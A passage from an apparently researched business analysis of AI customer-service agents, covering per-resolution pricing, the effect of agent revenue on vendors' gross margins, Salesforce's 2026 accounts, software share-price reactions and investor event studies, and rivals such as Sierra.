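A shop's bill also rises as the agent improves. If the resolution rate in the example goes from 40% to 65%, the monthly bill at Fin's price rises from $3,960 to $6,435. The shop's staff then have 2,500 fewer requests to handle each month, which is worth the extra money if the shop can use those hours elsewhere or stop paying for them. But a manager who budgeted for 40% has to explain the overrun. Macha charges about 40 cents per request whether or not its agent resolves it, and Abbas calculates that at 3,000 requests a month, Fin becomes more expensive than Macha once it resolves about 40% of them.

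Vendors handle overruns differently. Fin lets customers set a hard limit on outcomes. When a HubSpot customer runs out of credits, HubSpot by default adds another paid block, and the customer keeps paying for it until the contract ends, even if its usage falls.

Pricing by outcome also makes the vendor's revenue hard to forecast. Bettles told Chargebee that forecasting Fin's revenue means predicting how many conversations customers will have, how often Fin will join them and how often it will succeed. The team now uses machine learning for this, which Bettles had never expected to need. Fin also sells prepaid "buckets" of outcomes to businesses with seasonal demand. If a shop pays $9,900 in November for 10,000 resolutions and uses 6,000 by the end of December, Fin has the cash but has earned only $5,940. It records the remaining $3,960 as deferred revenue because it still owes the shop 4,000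 resolutions. Fin may also have to reverse a charge from an earlier billing period if the customer returns to the same conversation.

Salesforce has had to change how it pays its salespeople. Part of their commission now depends on how much customers use what they bought.

### What an employee costs

Customers compare an agent's fee with the cost of having an employee handle the request, and estimates of that cost vary widely. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* puts it at roughly $10 to $15, without explaining the estimate. Gartner's January forecast implies that many offshore employees cost less than $3 per request.

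Sacra's range of $10 to $15 per request and the estimate of under $3 can both be right, because the cost depends on wages and on how long a request takes. At ten minutes per request, Sacra's range works out to $60 to $90 an hour, which is a lot for support work even with managers and office space included. At 20 minutes, it is $30 to $45 an hour, which is plausible in the United States. The lower estimate works out to less than $18 an hour at ten minutes per request.

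An agent mostly resolves the easy requests, which in the earlier example took five minutes, compared with an average of nine and a half. If the average request costs $3, an easy one costs about $1.58, which is more than Fin's 99 cents but less than the Help Agent's $2. If the average is $10, an easy request costs $5.26, well above every price per resolution in the table.

False resolutions narrow the gap further. If a fifth of the customers who stopped writing had given up, as in the earlier example of 760 counted resolutions, the shop would pay $1.13 for each real resolution by Fin.

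### Pressure on price

The cost of an employee limits what a vendor can charge, and competition can push the price far below that limit. HubSpot charged $1.00 per conversation until April 2026, then switched to 50 cents per resolution. At its 65% resolution rate, the switch cut the average fee per conversation by about two-thirds. Featurebase, a small competitor of Intercom, advertises its own agent at 49 cents per resolution in *How Much Does Intercom's Fin AI Cost?* (2026), which also lists eesel AI's agent at 40 cents per request.

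A better agent can still justify a higher fee. Suppose Fin resolves 76% of the shop's 10,000 requests and HubSpot's agent resolves 65%. Fin's bill would be $7,524 and HubSpot's $3,250, but Fin would leave 1,100 fewer requests for employees. The extra $4,274 is worth paying if employees would cost the shop more than $3.89 per request. A shop with American staff would probably choose Fin, while one with offshore staff might choose HubSpot. If HubSpot's agent matched Fin's resolution rate, Fin could charge more only for other advantages, such as working with several companies' help desks.

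Salesforce now charges $2 per resolution for the Help Agent and 99 cents for Fin. Fin already works with Salesforce's own help desk, so a large customer can ask why it should pay twice as much for the Help Agent. Abbas recommends that customers signing multi-year Fin contracts include a clause letting them reconsider, in case Salesforce changes the price.

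## What agent revenue does to a vendor's gross margin

At almost any price on the market, a vendor keeps less of each dollar it earns from an agent than of each dollar it earns from seats. If customers also buy fewer seats because of the agent, the vendor's gross profit may rise or fall, but its gross margin will almost certainly fall.

### One account, before and after

A hypothetical business rents 100 service seats at $100 each a month. The vendor collects $10,000 a month, spends $2,000 on hosting and support, and keeps $8,000. The business then gives up 40 seats and switches on the vendor's agent, which resolves 8,000 requests a month at 99 cents each. The vendor spends half of its agent revenue on running the agent.

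| Per month | 100 seats | 60 seats and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seat revenue | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Agent revenue | none | $7,920 |
| **Total revenue** | $10,000 | $13,920 |
| Gross profit on seats, at 80% | $8,000 | $4,800 |
| Gross profit on the agent, at 50% | none | $3,960 |
| **Gross profit** | $8,000 | $8,760 |
| **Gross margin** | 80% | 63% |

The vendor earns $760 more a month from this customer, and its gross margin has fallen by 17 points.

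The 40 lost seats used to bring in $3,200 of gross profit. To replace it out of $7,920 of revenue, the agent needs a margin of about 40%:

break-even agent margin = seat margin × seat revenue lost / agent revenue

At a 20% margin, the agent would add only $1,584 of gross profit, and the account's total gross profit would drop to $6,384, a fifth less than before. Revenue would still be 39% higher, so a vendor could report fast growth while its gross profit fell.

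The next table keeps the 8,000 resolutions and shows the account's monthly gross profit for different seat losses and agent margins.

| Seats lost | Agent margin 20% | Agent margin 50% | Agent margin 75% | Break-even margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,584 | $11,960 | $13,940 | 0% |
| 20 | $7,984 | $10,360 | $12,340 | 20% |
| 40 | $6,384 | $8,760 | $10,740 | 40% |
| 60 | $4,784 | $7,160 | $9,140 | 61% |

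Gross margin falls in all twelve cases, even when the business keeps every seat, because every agent margin in the table is below 80%. Gross profit rises in eight of them.

Losing 40 seats is a harsh assumption for a busy support desk, because it means each departing employee had been settling only 200 requests a month, or about ten a working day. If each employee settled 40 a day, 8,000 resolutions would replace fewer than ten employees, and the vendor would gain far more than it lost. At Fin's price and a 50% margin, the vendor needs about 162 resolutions a month to make up for each lost seat. Seat loss therefore hurts vendors most where seats are expensive and each employee handles a few long cases.

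A price war would do more damage. The agent in the example costs 49.5 cents per resolution to run. If a competitor forced the vendor down to HubSpot's price of 50 cents, the agent would earn $40 a month in gross profit, and the account's total gross profit would be $4,840.

### When the trade is worth making

The business in the example pays $3,920 more each month than it did for seats alone. If the 40 employees who left cost $4,000 a month each, it saves $160,000 a month in wages, so it can easily afford the agent. This is the best case for the vendor because the new revenue comes from the customer's wage budget, which is much larger than its software budget.

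But not every customer saves wages. Many of Intercom's customers were short of staff and used the agent to catch up. A business like that gets better service, but its finance department may still expect the software bill to stay at $10,000. If $4,000 of that budget went to the agent, the vendor would collect only $6,000 for seats, and its gross profit would fall unless the agent's margin were at least the 80% it earns on seats.

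The calculation also changes if the vendor would lose the seats anyway. If it refuses to sell an agent, a rival may sell one to the same customer, leaving the vendor with 60 seats and $4,800 of gross profit. An agent with a 20% margin looked like a mistake compared with the original $8,000, but here it would add $1,584. If the vendor thinks there is an even chance of losing the seats to a rival, its break-even margin falls from 40% to 20%. This is McCabe's argument for building Fin, and it is stronger in customer service, where rivals already sell good agents, than in marketing.

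Some vendors accept a lower margin to keep customers. Vanta, which sells software for security compliance, pays for its agent's tokens itself. Rajaram quotes its chief executive, Christina Cacioppo, as saying "We're taking lower margin" while customers learn to use the agent. About a quarter of customers use it, and Cacioppo believes that raising the share to three-quarters would materially improve retention.

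Better retention could justify even the 20% margin. A vendor that loses 8% of its business a year keeps an account for 12.5 years on average. If the agent cut the loss to 6%, the average would be nearly 17 years, and an account earning $6,384 a month would bring in slightly more over its lifetime than one earning $8,000 did before, ignoring the lower value of later years. But Salesforce's attrition was about 8% in July 2026, in line with the year before, according to its quarterly filing as reproduced by the data site OpenCapital. Two years of selling agents have not visibly improved its retention.

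### What Salesforce's margins show

Salesforce is still in the top row of the table. Its seat numbers were growing in August, and it attributes its subscription revenue growth mainly to new business, with price a minor factor. Any effect of agents on its gross margin so far should therefore come from the cost of running them.

Salesforce's cost of delivering subscriptions and support began to climb quickly in 2026. It had grown 7.7% a year, from $5.06 billion in fiscal 2022 to $6.8 billion in fiscal 2026, by OpenCapital's count. Total revenue grew about 9% a year over the last two of those years, according to Salesforce, so margins had room to improve. Then the cost rose 21% in the quarter to April 2026 and 23% in the quarter to July, while subscription revenue grew 14% and 12%.

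The quarterly filing also has enough detail to exclude the amortisation of acquired technology. The last column does this, assuming that all the amortisation in cost of revenue belongs to subscriptions.

| Quarter ending | Gross margin, whole company | Subscriptions and support | Subscriptions without amortisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 77.0% | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| July 2025 | 78.1% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
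| April 2026 | 76.9% | 81.6% | 83.9% |
| July 2026 | 76.7% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

The company-wide margin hardly moved between the two April quarters, because Salesforce's loss on consulting shrank from $122 million to $77 million and offset a fall in the subscription margin. Between the two July quarters the consulting loss doubled, from $51 million to $103 million, and the whole decline showed in the company-wide margin. The figure in the last column is the better guide to AI costs, and it fell by half a point in the year to April and 1.1 points in the year to July.

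The company's gross margin fell 1.4 points in the July quarter. Higher running costs for subscriptions, amortisation and the bigger consulting loss lowered it by roughly 1, 0.6 and 0.5 points respectively. Subscriptions also made up a larger share of revenue than a year earlier, which added back about 0.7 points because they are far more profitable than consulting.

That one point of running costs covers more than AI. Salesforce attributes it to "hosting services and generative AI technologies" without separating the two. It has also been closing some of its own data centres, which would move work to rented servers even if no customer used an agent. Informatica, which joined Salesforce in November 2025, brought its own hosting and support costs. If those costs took the same share of revenue as in the rest of the business, subscription costs excluding Informatica grew by about 15% over the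 year, while subscription revenue excluding Informatica grew by 7%. Even if Informatica's costs took twice that share, the remaining costs would have grown faster than the remaining revenue.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what Salesforce earns on its agents. Excluding amortisation, its subscription costs in the July quarter were about $118 million higher than if they had grown in line with revenue. Quarterly agent revenue was about $265 million higher than a year before. If the new agent revenue caused all of the extra cost, it earned a gross margin of about 40%.

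The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the $118 million went on ordinary hosting or on AI features that customers do not pay for separately, which would make the true margin on agents higher. But Salesforce also uses agents on its own help desk, and the wages of support staff count as cost of revenue. If each of the roughly 4,000 support jobs that Benioff said the company had cut cost $100,000 a year, the saving would be $100 million a quarter, or 0.9 points of gross margin. Part of that saving came before July 2025, and some of the staff moved to other departments, but the rest offsets an equal amount of AI spending, which would make the true margin on agents lower.

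### Where AI costs sit in the accounts

Gross margin depends on which costs a company counts as cost of revenue, and a vendor could count several agent costs either there or as operating expenses. Suppose a vendor earns $20 million from an agent and spends $8 million on inference for paying customers, $4 million on staff who set the agent up and $2 million on free trials. The agent's gross margin is 60% if only the inference counts as cost of revenue and 30% if all three costs do. Operating profit is the same in both cases.

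Salesforce counts the people who set up its software as consultants, so their wages lower its gross margin. It says that consulting helps it win larger subscription contracts and may continue to cost more than it earns. In effect, Salesforce spends some of its gross profit on selling subscriptions.

The cost of free use is harder to classify. Salesforce includes hosting and support for free Slack users in cost of revenue, which lowers its gross margin. A vendor that treats free agent credits as a way to find customers might instead put their cost under sales and marketing.

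Free credits can also change how much agent revenue a vendor reports. When a contract covers several products, accounting rules require the vendor to divide the price among them, generally in proportion to what each would cost alone. Suppose a business pays the usual $10,000 for its seats, and the vendor adds free agent credits that normally cost $2,500. The vendor would record $8,000 of seat revenue and $2,000 of agent revenue, though the customer paid nothing extra for the credits. Salesforce lists these stand-alone prices among the estimates that require the most judgement. Its premium editions combine seats with agents, and it reported that bookings for them more than doubled in one quarter.

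Salesforce generally spreads subscription revenue evenly over the contract, while it pays for inference as customers use the agent. A $120,000 licence for a year of unlimited use might incur inference costs of $6,000 in the first quarter, $9,000 in the second, $15,000 in the third and $24,000 in the fourth. Its gross margin would be 55% for the year, but would fall from 80% in the first quarter to 20% in the fourth. Margins on new licences may therefore look best just after the sale, before usage grows.

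When a contract ties the fee to savings or extra sales, the vendor might pay for months of inference before it can record any of the fee as revenue. Salesforce's accounting policy, for example, allows the company to include a contingent fee in revenue only when it will probably not have to reverse a significant part of that fee.

Training its own model is the easiest way for a vendor to move expenses out of cost of revenue. A vendor that rents a model pays for the supplier's training through the token price, and the whole bill counts as cost of revenue. Suppose it spends $10 million a year on tokens, then switches to its own model, which costs $2 million a year to run and $8 million a year in engineers' salaries. The salaries count as research and development, so gross profit rises by $8 million while operating profit stays the same. Some of the margin that Fin gained from Apex will come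 from this change in accounting.

If another company buys the model, the buyer amortises part of the price, which lowers its gross margin. Salesforce's gross margin will fall by the amortisation of whatever part of Fin's $3.6 billion price it assigns to technology. Amortisation of the part it assigns to customer lists and brand names will count as sales and marketing, where such charges came to $288 million in the July quarter. If Salesforce assigned $3 billion of the nearly $12 billion it is paying for Fin, Braze and Cresta to technology and amortised it over five years, the charge would be $150 million a quarter, or about 1.3 points of gross margin. Investors could easily mistake that charge for the cost of running agents.

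Salesforce's gross margin reflects only part of its AI spending, because some of that spending is recorded as research and development. Research and development expense rose 14% between the two July quarters. Management named hosting and generative AI among the causes, and gave nearly the same explanation for cost of revenue.

### How the operating margin reached 36.4%

Salesforce's operating margin has held up better than its gross margin. The table gives the version under standard accounting rules and the adjusted one.

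| Quarter ending | Operating margin | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20.0% | 33.1% |
| July 2025 | 22.8% | 34.3% |
| October 2025 | 21.3% | 35.5% |
| July 2026 | 20.5% | 34.1% |
| October 2026 | 22.8% | 36.4% |

The figures come from Salesforce's own results, except those for October 2026, which are from 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Salesforce's filing.

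In August, Salesforce forecast a full-year operating margin of 20.1%, or 34.3% after adjustments. The adjusted figure adds back 9.0 points for stock-based pay, 4.4 for the amortisation of acquired companies and 0.8 for restructuring and the costs of making acquisitions. Salesforce did not add back inference, so the cost of running agents lowers both margins. But the adjusted margin excludes the amortisation of a purchased model and the shares paid to engineers who build one.

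Adjusted margins can hide a real change. At the start of the fiscal year, Salesforce forecast a margin of 20.9% under standard accounting rules and 34.3% adjusted. By August it had lowered the standard forecast by 0.8 points and left the adjusted one unchanged, so the entire decline came from costs that the adjusted figure excludes.

Adjustments do not explain the rise in Salesforce's operating margin in the October quarter, because the standard margin rose by 1.5 points over the year and the adjusted margin by only 0.9. On revenue of $11.6 billion, 0.9 points is about $105 million, so Salesforce needed its other costs to grow only slightly more slowly than revenue. That is not difficult for a company that spends a third of its revenue on sales and marketing. Administrative savings alone can provide most of the gain. Between the two July quarters, administrative costs fell by $9 million while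 revenue rose by 11%, which added 0.8 points to the operating margin. Recent job cuts should also have raised the adjusted margin, which includes the lower wage bill but excludes the severance payments. Informatica helped too, by adding $470 million of revenue, while the adjusted margin excludes the related amortisation.

The cost of running agents remained small relative to the rest of the business. EconoTimes reported 7.2 billion AI tasks for the October quarter. If inference cost an average of one cent per task, the total would be $72 million, or 0.6% of revenue. At five cents, it would be $360 million, or 3.1%, and the rise in operating margin would have been much harder to achieve. The lower figure is more likely because most of the tasks are probably small steps.

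Operating margin also excludes interest. Salesforce's interest expense rose from $67 million to $473 million between the two July quarters, mainly because it borrowed to buy back shares. In the October quarter its operating cash flow fell by 29%, according to Xinhua, even as its operating margin rose. Neither the higher interest expense nor the lower cash flow is much evidence about the effect of agents.

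### Cheap models and other companies' data centres

On an earnings call in December 2025, reported in Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025), Benioff gave another explanation of how Salesforce protects its margins. He said that all the leading language models are good and Salesforce can swap one for another, so "the lowest cost one is the best one for us". He added that Salesforce builds no data centres and will benefit from falling prices as others build them.

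Salesforce's token bill was too small at the time to test any of this. Agentforce had processed 3.2 trillion tokens since its launch, which would have cost $16 million at a generous average of $5 per million, or about 0.04% of a year's revenue. Salesforce could have paid several times as much without any visible effect on its gross margin. The bill will matter more as use grows, and the subscription margin has already fallen since Benioff spoke.

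Choosing the cheapest model makes sense when several do the job equally well, but a vendor that charges per resolution can earn more with a costlier model that resolves more requests. Salesforce seems to accept this, since it bought Fin partly for Apex. If models were as interchangeable as Benioff suggested, Apex would have been worth much less.

Renting data-centre capacity instead of owning it helps Salesforce's cash more clearly than its gross margin. Salesforce expects capital expenditure of only about 1.5% of revenue this year, roughly $700 million, and it does not risk owning idle servers. But the rent counts as cost of revenue and includes the owner's profit. If Salesforce owned the servers, their depreciation would count as cost of revenue instead, and it could be higher or lower than the rent, depending on how heavily the servers were used.

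Renting also leaves Salesforce dependent on other companies' prices. In its filing, Salesforce lists its reliance on outside infrastructure providers and the difficulty of securing enough data centre capacity as risks to its results. It also intends to spend more on AI, agents and cloud services, and expects that the timing may make cost of revenue, and therefore gross margin, fluctuate as a share of revenue.

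## How investors have reacted

Investors often value a software company as a multiple of its gross profit, because gross profit has to cover all other costs and the shareholders' return. A vendor with a lower gross margin should therefore be worth less per dollar of revenue. Software share prices moved much further in 2026 than lower margins would explain, mostly in response to other news.

### What a lower margin does to a valuation

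A company valued at ten times gross profit is worth 8 times its revenue if its gross margin is 80%, and 5.5 times if its gross margin is 55%. At the lower margin, it needs about 45% more revenue to earn the same gross profit.

The multiple also depends on growth. Suppose two vendors each have $100 million of revenue. One sells seats at an 80% margin and grows 10% a year, while the other sells agents at a 55% margin and grows 40% a year.

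| | Seat vendor | Agent vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit now | $80 million | $55 million |
| Gross profit in two years | $97 million | $108 million |
| Gross profit in three years | $106 million | $151 million |
| Value in three years, at ten times gross profit | $1,065 million | $1,509 million |
| Price today that earns an investor 10% a year | $800 million | $1,134 million |

An investor who trusts these forecasts would pay more than 20 times gross profit for the agent vendor and ten times for the seat vendor. But the agent vendor is worth only $700 million today if its growth falls to 10% after the first year. Salesforce, whose revenue rose 11% in the July quarter, partly because of an acquisition, looks more like the seat vendor, so its investors have less growth to make up for a thinner margin.

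Valuing a company on a multiple of gross profit can also understate how much a lower gross margin reduces its operating profit. If the gross margin of the seat vendor in the first section fell from 80% to 75%, its gross profit would drop by about 6%, but its operating profit would drop by a quarter, from $20 million to $15 million, unless it cut operating expenses.

### The SaaSpocalypse

Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January 2026. On Friday 30 January it released 11 plug-ins that adapt Cowork to particular jobs, including one that reviews contracts. Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, reports that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, lost about 15% of its value and LegalZoom nearly 20%. DocuSign, Salesforce and Adobe lost 7% to 11%. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, dates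 the legal plug-in to Monday 2 February and says investors cut the value of technology shares by $285 billion within 24 hours.

Jeffrey Favuzza, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse". The Australian Computer Society reported that the S&P 500 software and services index fell about 8% in a week and had lost about $1 trillion in value since 28 January. The plug-ins came out two days after that date, so they cannot account for all of the loss.

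Later in February, Anthropic named partners for Cowork, and KELO reported that shares in several of them rose, including Slack's owner, Salesforce. By late March, software shares were about 8% below their level at the end of January, according to Kahn. They fell again after Anthropic unveiled a new model, Claude Mythos. *AI Disruption Jitters Return* (markettradersdaily, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the software index fell 2.6% in one day, leaving it down 25.5% for the year.

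One software fund rose 41% between April and mid-October, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*. For comparison, an index that has lost 25.5% has to rise 34% to recover. On 6 October software shares reached their highest level of the year, which Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, attributes to a sharp rise in earnings forecasts. Several analysts told Reuters that investors had largely overstated the threat from AI. By late November software shares had done about as well over the year as chip makers' shares, according to Herbert (2026) in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic.

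Salesforce's shares did not recover with the rest. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, reports that after the company's December results they were down about 27% for the year. Even if that includes the fall of more than 10% that followed the results, they were already down nearly a fifth before then.

### Thin margins, lost seats or slow growth

Investors could have marked down software shares because AI revenue earns lower margins, because they expect agents to reduce the number of paid seats or replace the software, or because they expect slower growth. Each reason would produce a different pattern of share price declines.

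| Reason for the fall | News that should move the shares | Vendors that should fall most |
|---|---|---|
| Thin margins on AI revenue | Gross margin forecasts, token prices | Those earning the most from agents |
| Fewer seats, or software replaced | New AI products, seat numbers | Those that charge by the seat for work an agent can do |
| Slower growth | Revenue forecasts, signed contracts | Those whose growth forecasts fall most |

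Thin margins are a poor explanation for the fall in share prices in February. No vendor's costs changed when Anthropic released a plug-in for reviewing contracts, and the companies that lost most sold legal information and documents, not agents. Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* attributes the selling to several fears. The first three are that customers will buy their agents elsewhere, that seat pricing will become obsolete, and that start-ups will use AI to copy complex products. Goldman Sachs' *Which Software Companies Will Benefit from AI?* (2026) lists six things for investors to check in a software company, including whether it charges by the user and whether it owns the system of record, but not the cost of running agents.

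The margin explanation fits the later part of the year slightly better. Token prices fell sharply in the second half of 2026 while software shares rose, but the rise began in April, before the largest price cuts. Cheaper tokens may still have been one reason analysts raised their earnings forecasts.

Fear of replacement fits the timing of the share price moves much better. Shares fell when Anthropic released products that do office work, and some recovered when it named software companies as partners, which made it look less like a competitor. Goldman Sachs analyst Matthew Martino described the worry that people will do their work in agents instead, reducing existing software to "passive data stores" with less pricing power.

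Salesforce has mixed results on Goldman's checks. Charging largely by the seat makes it vulnerable, but its system of record is hard to displace.

Not everyone thought the fear was justified. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CNBC that agents would use existing software instead of ending the need for it. Huang is not neutral, since Nvidia gains if agents spread and software companies are among its customers' customers. James Cortada, a historian of information technology at the University of Minnesota, told Kahn that companies took most of a decade to move from their own servers to the cloud. He thinks few will risk replacing a payroll or purchasing system with code that AI wrote for them.

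Oliver Hart, an economist at Harvard, thinks AI gives customers less reason to build their own software because it makes it cheaper for vendors to customise their products. But he also thinks vendors give customers a reason to build when they lock in customers' data or charge for moving it. He adds that some customers may start building just to get a better contract from their vendor.

Such a threat could hurt even a vendor that never loses a customer. If a vendor with a $100 seat and $20 of costs has to give a 10% discount, its gross margin falls only from 80% to about 78%, but its gross profit falls by 12.5%. Kahn compares software with printing. After desktop publishing arrived, the number of American print shops rose to 62,000 in 1995, and the extra competition pushed down margins until the industry consolidated. Software margins could shrink in the same way even if inference cost nothing.

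Slower expected growth explains the size of the fall in software valuations better than thinner margins do. Goldman Sachs estimated in February that valuations at their recent peak had implied medium-term revenue growth of 15% to 20% a year, and that the lower valuations implied only 5% to 10%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a company's revenue after five years would be 36% lower than previously expected. A vendor with an 80% gross margin would lose as much gross profit from thinner margins alone if its margin fell to about 51%. Salesforce's subscription margin fell by less than two points in the year to July.

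Investors' concerns about slowing growth are hard to separate from their concerns about AI replacing seats, because losing seats slows growth. The sector's recovery helps a little to distinguish them. Earnings forecasts had risen by October, even though the AI products that made investors fear for vendors' seats in February kept improving. Martino argued in February that the selling reflected a change in sentiment, not a sudden decline in the businesses. The recovery supports that view, although vendors with multi-year contracts would not have lost many seats by October in any case.

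### Event studies

An event study compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return expected from its usual relationship to the market. The difference, called the abnormal return, estimates the effect of the news.

The research firm Prometeia applied this method to S&P 500 companies, and the events it studied included 13 in generative AI between May 2025 and February 2026. In the ten days after those 13 events, software and IT companies returned 0.75% less than expected on average, according to FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*. After events between 2022 and 2025, they had returned 0.37% more than expected. Prometeia links the reversal to how quickly models are improving, which makes it easier for investors to imagine AI replacing existing software.

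The effect is small compared with the sell-off. Thirteen falls of 0.75% compound to about 9%, while software shares lost roughly a quarter of their value early in 2026. Prometeia's group of companies is broader than software, so its result may understate the effect on software companies, but much of the fall probably happened outside the days around AI news or had other causes.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines how shares in 31 American-listed companies moved when Anthropic publicised agents that modernise old computer code. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, shares in eight companies that earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems, among them IBM and Accenture, did 6.4% worse than expected. Shares in sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems did 2.6% worse than expected. Investors seem to have marked down the companies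 that sell the work more than those that buy it, which fits the explanation that they expect agents to replace that work.

Almost all of the 6.4% gap came on 23 February, when CNBC covered the subject the day before the event. Over the next two days the gap was 0.9%. In a regression that also accounts for how often each company's filings mention old systems, the extra fall for the eight sellers was 2.6 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

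The study can't measure how far software vendors fell, because its benchmark is seven large technology companies, including Salesforce, Adobe and Microsoft, whose average abnormal return is zero by construction. If the seven rose that week as Anthropic's partners recovered, part of the 6.4% gap reflects the benchmark companies' gain.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that American companies with the most exposure to AI use outperformed in the days around major model releases. It measures exposure by how closely a company's shares had moved with weekly data on AI use over the previous 13 weeks, then compares the most and least exposed groups around 29 releases by leading developers and 36 by others.

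All three studies use news about what AI can do, so they help to test the fear of replacement but not the effect of inference costs on margins. To test that effect, researchers would need to find vendors that lowered their gross margin forecast because of AI but not their revenue forecast, and compare their share price changes with those of similar vendors on the same day.

### Salesforce in August and December

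Salesforce's own results offer a rougher test. In August 2026 it reported that its gross margin had fallen by 1.4 points over the year, partly because of hosting and AI costs. The shares should have fallen if margins were investors' main concern, but Yang Chen covered the results under a headline saying that Salesforce had soared, and asked whether the "software doomsday" was over. Investors learned on the same day that seats had grown and that Agentforce's recurring revenue had more than tripled, both of which bear on replacement and growth. They may also have expected the lower margin and already priced it in.

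In December, Salesforce's operating margin rose, but its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Wheatley compares the results and forecasts with analysts' expectations.

| | Salesforce | Analysts' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, October quarter | $11.63 billion | $11.47 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share, October quarter | $4.14 | $3.44 |
| Free cash flow, October quarter | $1.47 billion | $1.94 billion |
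| Revenue forecast, January quarter | $12.14–12.29 billion | $12.34 billion |
| Adjusted earnings forecast, January quarter | $3.39–3.41 a share | $3.55 a share |
| Forecast growth in contracted revenue | 9% | 11% |

Contracted revenue here means revenue that customers have committed to and that falls due within 12 months. It is an early sign of growth, and analysts had hoped for more.

Most of the forecast slowdown in Salesforce's revenue growth, from 13% in the October quarter to between 8% and 10% in the next, comes from the timing of its Informatica acquisition in November 2025. Informatica supplied $470 million of October-quarter revenue and nothing a year earlier. Without it, Xinhua's figures imply growth of about 9%. The January quarter will be the first in which the year-earlier figures also include Informatica, so the growth rate would have dropped even if the rest of the business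 had kept growing at the same pace.

Analysts knew about Informatica, however, and the midpoint of Salesforce's revenue forecast was still about $125 million, or 1%, below what they expected. Salesforce expected exchange rates to reduce its revenue by around $50 million, which may explain part of the gap.

The earnings forecast fell short by about 4%, and lower revenue may not explain all of that. At an adjusted operating margin of around 35%, losing $125 million of revenue without saving any costs would reduce operating profit by about 3%. The remaining percentage point could come from higher costs, including the cost of AI, or from interest, tax or the number of shares.

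Salesforce's share buybacks also make its earnings per share look stronger. Earnings per share rose 13% in the October quarter under standard accounting rules, while net income fell 2.5%, which implies about 14% fewer shares than a year before.

The slower growth outlook is the most likely reason the shares fell in December, because it was the main disappointment in the forecasts and investors had been paying for growth. But Salesforce also missed the forecast for free cash flow by nearly 25%, had agreed to spend more than $8 billion on Braze and Cresta since the previous results, and left out a figure that investors had been following. The after-hours price doesn't show how much each piece of news released that evening contributed to the fall.

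### The figure Salesforce stopped publishing

Salesforce stopped reporting Agentforce's annual recurring revenue while the figure was still rising. According to Faisal, the company had published it in each of the four previous quarters. Salesforce instead reported that its agents had completed 7.2 billion Agentic Work Units, up from 4 billion in the July quarter under a revised counting method.

Salesforce has not given a detailed reason for the missing figure. When it merged its revenue lines into two broad categories earlier in the year, it said this was because Agentforce was "deeply embedded across every application" (Salesforce, 2026). Faisal similarly explains the missing figure by saying that Salesforce increasingly includes agents in the licences customers already buy, which makes it hard to say how much of the price belongs to the agent.

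The Agentforce name has also become a less useful label. In September Salesforce removed it from the names of its leading products, and *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sales Cloud had its old name back. The revenue figure already included Slackbot and Headless 360, and the next one might have included Fin's revenue too.

Semafor, which first pointed out the omission, read it less kindly, noting that companies usually stop publishing a number when it no longer helps their story. Faisal adds, however, that this does not prove the revenue fell. July's 240% growth would have been harder to match in October because recurring revenue a year earlier had already reached $540 million, so Agentforce would have needed about $1.84 billion. At July's level of $1.5 billion, growth would have slowed to about 180%, which is still fast but would have given analysts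 an obvious slowdown to write about on the same day as a weak forecast.

Agentforce's task count is not a substitute for its revenue figure, because revenue per task can change. In the July quarter it earned roughly $375 million, or about 9 cents for each of the 4 billion tasks on the new count. At the same rate, the 7.2 billion tasks in the October quarter would have brought in about $675 million, or $2.7 billion a year. But if customers mostly used more of the licences and credits they had already bought, revenue might have stayed at $375 million, or about 5 cents a task.

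If each task costs Salesforce 3 cents to run, the gross margin on Agentforce would be 68% at 9.4 cents of revenue a task and 42% at 5.2 cents. Quarterly gross profit would be $459 million in the first case and $159 million in the second. Outsiders can still see the cost of delivering all subscriptions, which will rise in both cases, but they can no longer see the agent revenue. The rough 40% margin estimated from the July accounts relied on that revenue, so they can't repeat the calculation for October.

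Faisal also reports that AI product bookings grew 180% from a year earlier. Bookings are orders that become revenue later, and a booking for an edition that combines seats with agents may contain little new agent revenue. Investors can learn more from total subscription growth, excluding acquisitions. If agents are adding revenue faster than seats are losing it, that growth rate should rise, regardless of how Salesforce labels its products.

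## How venture-funded rivals compare

Sierra and Decagon, both founded in 2023, are the main AI-native sellers of customer service agents. Salesforce's shares fell about 27% in 2026, but private investors nearly doubled their valuation of Sierra between May and November.

### Sierra

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce who now chairs OpenAI, founded Sierra with Clay Bavor. Its agents answer customers in writing and by phone, and by October 2025 phone calls had become its main business, according to Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies. Sierra's customers include JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo and the health insurer Cigna, and half of its customers have revenue above $1 billion.

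Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) announced that the company was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this is almost double the May valuation. Sierra's ARR has passed $400 million. Sacra estimates that it was $26 million at the end of 2024, $130 million a year later and $200 million in May 2026, so the latest doubling took about five months.

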